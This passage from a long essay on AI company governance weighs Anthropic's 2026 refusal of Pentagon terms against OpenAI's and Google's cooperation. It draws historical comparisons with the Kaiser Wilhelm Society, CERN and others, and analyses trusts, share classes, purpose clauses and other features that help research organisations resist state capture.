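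By the end of 2026, Google and OpenAI had dropped their general bans and were supplying the Pentagon, while Anthropic had kept its two limits and could not supply it. Anthropic's refusal came from its chief executive, not from a staff revolt. Protests at the other two companies changed particular contracts and wording but could not make a policy permanent.

### Should a supplier yield to an elected government?

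Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A serious argument lies behind this accusation. Voters elect a government to decide how to defend the country, and a supplier that limits what the armed forces may do with its product substitutes its own judgement for the public's. On this view, suppliers should accept any lawful use.

Anthropic did not dispute the widely held view that elected governments should decide on defence. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But this authority depends on the government staying within the law and answering to voters. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's leaders cooperated with Hitler, who had become chancellor legally, and by the time his government had destroyed the other checks on its power, they had little chance to reconsider. Their example shows that a duty to supply whatever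 a lawfully appointed government wants would be far too broad, though it doesn't mean that a company should be as suspicious of an ordinary democratic government as of Hitler's.

A supplier's limits may not replace public judgement. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A company that declines a contract does not stop the army from acting. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

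This reply works better before a contract starts than after an army has come to rely on the product. Claude was already part of military systems in 2026, and removing it was going to take months. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer who has to phone a company for permission during an operation would understandably see it as a veto.

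Whether a refusal amounts to a veto also depends on whether anyone else can do the work. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's agreement within hours suggests he was right. Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon and perhaps left it with a somewhat worse system, but did not stop it from using AI. The objection that a refusal is a veto would be much stronger if only one company could supply an essential system, or if all of them refused together. The Defense Production Act exists partly for such cases, and a government that used it would have to defend its order under that law.

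But the designation weakens this reply because it discourages rivals from refusing too. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also describes more uncertainty for contractors. A government can't reasonably say that one company's refusal is unnecessary because it has other suppliers, and then punish the refusal so heavily that those suppliers are afraid to refuse.

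The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law also has some value. Congress can restrict the military and courts can stop illegal surveillance, so a software company is not the public's only protection. But the executive branch usually decides first what the law allows, often in secret, and a court may not rule until years later. The law also protects companies from the state, as the California ruling shows.

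Anthropic's case is weakest on surveillance. A company that says the law has not kept up with technology is relying on its own view of what the law should be. Many people would share this view, but nobody elected Anthropic to act on it. The limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend, because a supplier that believes its product will fail dangerously has good reason to say so and refuse to sell it for that purpose.

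The argument from democracy shows that the government may take its business elsewhere, and probably that a supplier must not secretly interfere with a system it has delivered. It does not show that a company has to sell, or that the state may punish it for refusing. The best test of a legitimate refusal is whether it is, in Henderson's phrase, "honest and upfront". An open refusal can still be a bad decision, for example if it leaves a democracy worse defended against an attack. But voters can see it, other companies can step in, and Congress can change the law if it thinks the company is wrong.

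### Are individual researchers responsible?

A company's refusal does little to settle the responsibility of people who work in AI, since most of them never negotiate with an army. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, of the Mila AI institute in Montreal, argue that researchers share responsibility for AI weapons even if they have never worked on one. They use Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", a person who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it or directly causing the harm.

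Their argument starts with money. The Pentagon has funded AI since the 1960s, and in 2023 it provided 95 percent of federal AI funding. The potential value of its AI spending rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in one year, though actual spending was probably a good deal lower. They cite a study of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that even calls for "basic research" could favour projects that trained students for defence work or built long-term ties with the Pentagon. Companies then develop the research into products and sell some of them to armies, while researchers gain grants, high salaries and status.

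This makes it harder for a scientist to say that basic research has nothing to do with its uses. Planck and his colleagues made a similar claim after 1945 to protect their institutes. The paper also distinguishes between contributors. A tenured professor can turn down military money more safely than a foreign student can, much as directors in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had choices that their assistants lacked.

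But being implicated is a very broad condition. If it covers everyone who has contributed to modern AI, it gives little guidance on who should stop doing what. The paper recommends refusing military funding where possible, forming unions and protesting, but doesn't address whether some military work might be justified. A researcher in a country facing invasion could accept that killing is a terrible harm and still think that refusing to help would lead to more killing.

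More troublingly, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also suggest that those who can't avoid military funding look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective direct action. If that meant secretly weakening a system, it would be what the Pentagon wrongly suspected Anthropic of planning. It would also make honest refusal harder for everyone else, because governments would have better reason to distrust any supplier with moral objections.

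### Telling the government first

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it voluntarily continued to help other parts of the government. In April 2026 it briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing the model outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, began using the model.

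A more important example came on 5 December, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the public faces no immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

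Three days earlier the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard banks use online.

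There are good reasons for what the companies did. Security researchers normally warn whoever can repair a flaw before publishing it. No single firm can repair a weakness in algorithms that much of the internet uses, so it makes sense to warn a government first, since it sets standards and runs vulnerable networks. Publishing the methods at once could have helped criminals and hostile states attack everyone who had not yet switched algorithms.

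But the American government also has an interest in breaking other countries' codes. An early warning could help it do that as well as protect its own messages, and it could decide which allies to brief. The public announcement reduces this advantage, since anyone can now start moving to the newer standards. But without the names of the algorithms, people don't know which of their systems are most at risk, and independent mathematicians can't check the work.

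In terms of the six decisions that make up an institute's independence, the companies have limited their own freedom to publish and given one government a head start in using the results. As far as outsiders know, they did so by choice, and they can still publish the methods later. Their control over publication would be tested more if most users had switched to the new standards and the government still wanted the methods kept secret.

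## Which governance features help AI research organisations resist capture?

Dario Amodei could refuse the Pentagon in February 2026 because nobody with power over Anthropic overruled him. Another chief executive could have agreed just as freely, and OpenAI's did within hours. How an AI company responds to a government therefore depends heavily on who appoints its leaders, who can remove them and what rules bind them while they are in office.

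### Who controls the AI companies?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and a non-profit still controls it. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, an American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27, but only the foundation appoints the company's board. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, so for now its role as an owner matters much more than its charitable work.

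OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept this restructuring. It signed a memorandum with California that gave the foundation a year to add a director who was not also on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics, notes that OpenAI met this condition about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so if the foundation ever has to restrain the company, most of its directors will also be directors of the company they are restraining.

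OpenAI is also considering a stock market listing in 2027. In July 2026, it added the heads of two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement to get a better price.

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share that lets it elect a majority of the board, now four of the seven directors. The trust has five seats, and Anthropic says it designed the arrangements so that trustees have no financial interest in the company. When the trust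 began in 2023, it elected only one of five directors, and that proportion grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)).

The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and elects the other three directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent, so they can't outvote the founders "regardless of how they vote", according to the filing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their holding company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then switch to staggered three-year terms, which would slow a buyer's attempt to replace the directors.

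The trust is less powerful than its four board seats suggest. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It can also lose its majority through a vacancy. In early October 2026, one of its seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post by loops (2026), the chief executive could break a tie on the board, so Amodei in effect had the deciding vote.

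Others can also override the trust. According to Fortune, a large enough majority of investors could have terminated it before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October, so outsiders had to guess at some of its terms.

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure, although its founders wanted one. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had negotiated for years for more autonomy. One idea was a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and merged the laboratory with its own AI research group in 2023. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025,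 DeepMind had no charter of its own to rely on. But its head, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement, so a charter might not have changed anything.

Many Chinese laboratories are privately owned, but the state has more ways to influence them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies must also let the Communist Party set up branches among their staff. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence started with government support. None of this proves that officials direct daily research, but a court would be unlikely to protect a Chinese laboratory that refused a military request, and outsiders would probably never hear about the refusal.

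OpenAI and Anthropic designed their governance structures mainly to restrain investors, and it is unclear whether the same structures would restrain a government. The older institutes have a longer record of dealing with government pressure.

### Features that resist outside force

A state that wants to take over an unwilling organisation can replace its leaders, withhold its money or change its legal basis. Control over appointments is probably the most valuable protection, because a new director can change nearly everything else, as Jander did after the ministry imposed him on Haber's institute. The Max Planck Society has kept control over its appointments since 1949, even when politicians pushed it to expand eastwards in the 1990s.

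A board's right to remove a leader offers little protection if the organisation can't survive the removal. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. No government has a seat on OpenAI's or Anthropic's board, but one with enough influence over a company's investors could perhaps defeat its board in the same way.

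Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor ministers appoint them. The trustees only have to give advance notice to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. This arrangement also means that nobody outside can easily correct a bad choice.

It also matters whom the trustees choose to join them. Of the four trustees in October 2026, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the American government on security. When an earlier trustee joined, Anthropic quoted the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, as saying that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition over AI. These trustees may recognise an improper demand sooner than most people would, but they may also find a request from the armed forces more reasonable. Officials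 in the Society's senate brought similar benefits and risks, though Mentzel sat there as a serving ministry official, whereas the trustees choose each other.

Having several independent funders makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. The best example is the Max Planck Society, whose costs the West German states shared, while the Alan Turing Institute, which had one dominant funder, is a clear failure. AI companies have customers instead. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, was little more than 1 percent of one quarter's sales. Anthropic could therefore give up government money more easily than any Kaiser Wilhelm Institute could.

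Anthropic's investors and suppliers are less diverse than its customers. Seven companies bought $26 billion of its shares privately alongside the public offering, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon and Google, which rent it computers, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent. These shares carry no general vote, but the suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner stresses that nobody has shown a supplier using these rights to apply pressure. But most of these suppliers are American companies that need export licences and want government contracts, so a government could put pressure on Anthropic through them. Having more funders also means having more people to satisfy, whatever their politics.

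A separate legal form protects an organisation from orders that apply only to state bodies, which is how the chemistry institute stayed outside the 50 percent rule of 1933. The protection ends when parliament passes a new law, as happened to the Hungarian Academy in 2019. Because Anthropic is a private company, it could go to court over the Pentagon's measures, which a testing office inside a ministry could not have done. Its status as a public benefit corporation also gives directors a legal reason to turn down a profitable contract, though it doesn't oblige them to. The drawback of this independence is that voters have less say over a technology that affects them a great deal.

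A purpose clause lasts only as long as the people who can amend it want it to. CERN's ban on military work has survived because every member state must agree to a change, while Google's executives could delete their own pledge. Anthropic's clause is harder to change than Google's pledge but easier than CERN's ban. Delaware law normally requires approval from both the board and a majority of shareholder votes to amend a company's charter, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block a change but can make one together. The larger problem is that the clause doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. Arming a democracy and refusing to arm it could both count as benefiting humanity in the long term. A precise ban would protect better against both force and temptation, but it would be harder to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

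A charter shared by several states gives each a reason to stop the others from taking over. States can also block each other without a charter. British opposition kept the Allied Control Council from passing a law to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, and this veto saved the Society's institutes. Agreements between states fail when one state sees more advantage in breaking them, as Germany did with the Hague Convention at Ypres. They are also slow; one set of CERN amendments took three years to come into force.

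No leading AI company has such a charter, and one looks less likely now than a few years ago. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes governments that want "sovereign" AI because they fear depending on others. Bego advises companies to organise themselves so that they can separate their operations by region if they have to. This would give a company customers and a legal base outside its home country, but it would also make it easier for each government to take over the operations in its region, since they could already run separately.

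### Features that check willing cooperation

None of this would have stopped Haber, who wanted to work for the army. Bego uses the term "patriotic tech" for companies that have voluntarily moved closer to armies and security services, and finds this trend worldwide, especially in the United States. Bego warns that companies and armies may come to depend on each other. If the trend continues, states will not need to force most AI companies to cooperate, and the governance features that matter will be those that allow people inside or outside a company to object.

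Limiting a single director's power is the most direct way to counter the Harnack principle. The advisory board at Haber's institute was too weak to do this. The Max Planck Society later allowed shared directorships, and at Halle in 2005 one director could publicly oppose a colleague of equal rank over military nanotechnology. The success was modest, because the guidelines on research risks that followed don't ban anything.

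At Anthropic the seven founders vote their special share together, and if most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. This stops any one founder from using the special share to control the company. But seven people who started a company together are likely to agree on the important questions, and when they do, shared leadership doesn't restrain them. It can also slow ordinary decisions, which is a real drawback in research.

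Staff can check their leaders by objecting or leaving. Junior scientists helped end the nerve gas project at the Max Planck Institute for Psychiatry in 1970, and Google's engineers got their company to leave Project Maven in 2018. Resignations alone do much less, because a state can usually find somebody else willing to do the work. When Haber, Freundlich and Polanyi resigned in 1933, the ministry filled their institute with people it preferred. Across German science, Heim and colleagues find that the regime replaced many of those it expelled with other good scientists, and that the losses were not "a crippling blow".

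OpenAI's crisis of 2023 further complicates the case for staff power, because employees used theirs to defeat the board that was supposed to supervise the chief executive. Anthropic has given its employees a class of shares with votes on limited matters, and if Mowshowitz is right, those votes could also help the founders overrule the trust. Employees who own stock have a financial interest in the decisions they oppose or support. A rule protecting people from dismissal when they object to a particular project is probably safer than giving the whole staff a vote on who runs the company. The company would still lose some confidentiality and time under such a rule.

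A duty to publish makes an institute less attractive to an army and makes secret work easier to notice. CERN has such a duty. Haber's institute was free to publish before 1914 but not obliged to, so it could stop as soon as the war began. AI companies today also publish what they choose. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they could decide alone to tell the American government first and withhold the methods. An unlimited duty to publish would have been dangerous in that case, but a narrower one could cover military contracts and their main terms instead of technical results. With such a duty in place, outsiders could have checked what OpenAI had promised the Pentagon in 2026.

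Control over the use of results is harder to keep. Microsoft was able to cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025 because it still ran the servers. The chemists who developed Zyklon B as an insecticide had no control over what the SS did with it. Anthropic was closer to the chemists' position than to Microsoft's, since it could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of a model it had delivered. A notification rule can help. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, so the trust's directors could try to prevent the transfer. But an army will reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't ask for any such control.

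Outside audits can expose cooperation that everyone inside an organisation prefers to keep quiet. In 1984 an opinion from the office of Hesse's data protection commissioner opened files that the Max Planck Society had refused to show Götz Aly. But a right of access is not enough, because auditors also need to know what exists, as the hidden brain slides of 2001 show.

California's conditions for OpenAI are a kind of audit, although the state set a fairly low bar. Anthropic's stock market listing is another, because it forced the company to disclose who votes for what. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors from outside the management. But a board committee can't replace an independent auditor, and a government auditor wouldn't help much if the danger were the government itself.

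| Feature | Mainly works against | Where it held | Where it failed | AI counterpart | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice of leaders | Force | Max Planck Society after 1949 | Haber's institute, 1933 and 1935 | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust | Bad choices are hard to correct |
| Several independent funders | Force | West German states from 1949 | Alan Turing Institute, 2025 | Commercial customers | More patrons to satisfy |
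| Separate legal form | Force | Chemistry institute, 1933–1938 | Hungarian institutes, 2019 | Public benefit corporation | Less say for voters |
| Purpose clause that insiders can't amend alone | Both | CERN | Google's pledge, 2018–2025 | Anthropic's charter, in part | Mistakes become permanent |
| Charter shared by several states | Force | CERN | Hague Convention, 1915 | None | Slow decisions |
| Limits on a single director | Consent | Halle, 2005, in part | Haber's institute, 1915 | Founders' joint vote | Slower research |
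| Protected dissent and exit | Consent | Munich, 1970; Google, 2018 | Resignations of 1933 | Staff protests, employee shares | Less confidentiality |
| Duty to publish | Consent | CERN | Haber's institute, 1914 | Voluntary publication | Can spread dangerous methods |
| Control over use | Consent | Microsoft, 2025 | Zyklon B | Contract terms, model restrictions | Lost contracts |
| Outside audit | Consent | Hesse, 1984 | Hidden slides, 2001 | California's conditions for OpenAI | Outsiders see secrets |

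The division between force and consent is rough. Public contracts, for example, also make it harder to coerce a company quietly. But an organisation needs both kinds of feature. Those against force would have protected Haber's freedom to build a gas laboratory, while the others alone might not prevent a state from replacing the director.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The best evidence comes from two neighbouring institutes within the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. The institutes for chemistry and physical chemistry had the same government and parent organisation but different funding. Lise Meitner kept her post at the chemistry institute for years after the physical chemistry institute had lost its Jewish scientists. But her Austrian citizenship and the army's greater interest in the physical chemistry institute's gas research may explain part of the difference.

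Comparisons between organisations are even weaker evidence. There are only about a dozen organisations to compare, and most are well known because something terrible happened or people fought in public. An institute that quietly refused military work would leave historians little to write about. The features also tend to occur together. CERN has a treaty, many funders, a duty to publish and a subject with few military uses, and nobody can say how much each contributes to its independence. The table therefore shows how a feature can work or fail, but not how often it will.

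AI companies are also much richer than the old institutes, but they have promised to spend a great deal. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. A year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would come to about $67 billion, and the company has other costs. The roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from its share sales gives it time. Over several years, though, a company with such commitments can't afford to lose many customers, and Hegseth's attempted boycott was meant to drive them away.

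The Kaiser Wilhelm institutes needed apparatus, coal and a building, while AI companies need advanced chips, which the American government can restrict, and large amounts of electricity, which requires permits and grid connections. A state could therefore pressure an AI company without changing its charter or its board. Heim and colleagues note that shortages of materials and money were usually the only limits that leading scientists met under Hitler. A government that allocates chips could reward cooperative companies in the same way.

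Competition makes a refusal easier to justify but less effective, as OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon showed. Staff are in a similar position. An AI engineer can change employers far more easily than a junior chemist could in 1933, but moving from Anthropic to Google doesn't put anyone out of reach of the American government. Debye escaped the German army's demands by moving to another country. If more countries build strong AI industries, as Bego thinks possible, moving abroad will become easier, though each of those governments may make its own demands.

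Courts make a larger difference. A Californian judge suspended most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. No court gave Haber's staff comparable help, and by then Hitler's government could make laws that broke the constitution. This is a good reason not to treat every dispute with an elected government as a repeat of 1933. But the appeals court in Washington upheld the narrower designation, and judges often defer to the executive on national security, especially in wartime. We can't learn from the Society's record how well courts would withstand years of such pressure, because German courts stopped being a serious obstacle so early.

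AI companies also differ from Haber's institute in Dahlem in that their most valuable result, a trained model, is a file that somebody can copy. The German army needed Haber's chemists to keep working, but an army that has a copy of a model can go on using it after the company objects. It will still want newer models, and it needs the company's staff and computers to get them, so the company keeps some influence. Even so, taking control of a model could be much quicker than taking control of the company, and most governance features protect only the company.

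### Can any internal rule stop a determined state?

A sceptic could reply that charters and trusts cannot protect an organisation from the state. A ministry wrote the Society's new statutes in 1937, the Russian parliament took the Academy's institutes in 2013, and Hungary's government had the votes to take its own academy's institutes in 2019. Every charter depends on laws that the state makes, and the state can also use the police. On this view, companies that spend months designing special shares are wasting their time, because the only protection worth having is a decent government.

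Governance rules can help protect a research institute because states are rarely determined to destroy one, and most have other priorities. A rule that forces a minister to pass a statute instead of sending a letter uses up parliamentary time and starts a public argument. It may also make taking control of the institute less attractive than buying from somebody else. Sceptics are right, though, that nothing in the Society's constitution could have saved it if Hitler's government had been determined to destroy it.

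Delay uses up an organisation's money and goodwill, but it is much more useful in a country with regular elections, where the government may lose office in the meantime. In Hungary the government changed in 2026, seven years after the Academy lost its institutes, and a longer fight in 2019 might have spared them part of the upheaval. In Germany the Society would have had to hold out for twelve years, through a world war.

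The most realistic aim for governance rules may be to make state pressure visible. Japan's prime minister could refuse to appoint six scholars, but the law made his departure from earlier practice obvious, and the dispute lasted for years. The Pentagon's demand became public because Anthropic refused it openly. If the company had given in quietly, the courts and Congress would have had nothing to examine. But a rule can't make people care about what it exposes. In 1933 everyone could see what was happening to the Society's Jewish staff, and few of their colleagues objected.

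### Who checks the owners?

Every protection from the state also protects an organisation's leaders, so others can do less if those leaders are the problem. Koppel could choose Haber against the ministry's wishes, but nobody would now call that a triumph of independence. Anthropic's founders have much more power than Koppel did, over a technology they consider potentially catastrophic. Public shareholders can't outvote them, and the trust that elects most of the board chooses its own members.

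Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, according to Lichtenberg, so the founders' defenders can reasonably argue that they have less to gain from chasing profit than most owners. The trust can also appoint directors who disagree with the founders. But the pledge doesn't limit a founder's power, because the special share would preserve their say even after they gave away 98 percent of their stock, as Lichtenberg points out. Like Haber, people can also misuse power for reasons other than money, including a sincere belief that they know best.

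The purpose clause gives the public little help, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Someone harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which suggests it may be better at preventing scandals than at judging whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

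Governments need to be able to inspect dangerous products, enforce safety rules and punish fraud, so a design that simply keeps the state out would be a mistake. A general law, which a parliament debates and a court can review, is different from an order to one company to change its product or its leaders. A company loses some freedom when it has to obey safety laws, as every business does, but it is well on the way to capture if an official can rewrite its contracts by threatening to ruin it.

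The line isn't always clear, because a government can write a general law with one company in mind. Opponents of Bavaria's ban on civil clauses would say it was similarly aimed at the universities it covers. Dividing the state's powers helps. California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose but has no military powers, and the Pentagon doesn't supervise charities. This lets one part of the state check the owners while making it harder for another part to take their place. Harnack wanted something close to this when he looked to the state to balance the donors, but he had only one state to work with, and it went to war in 1914.
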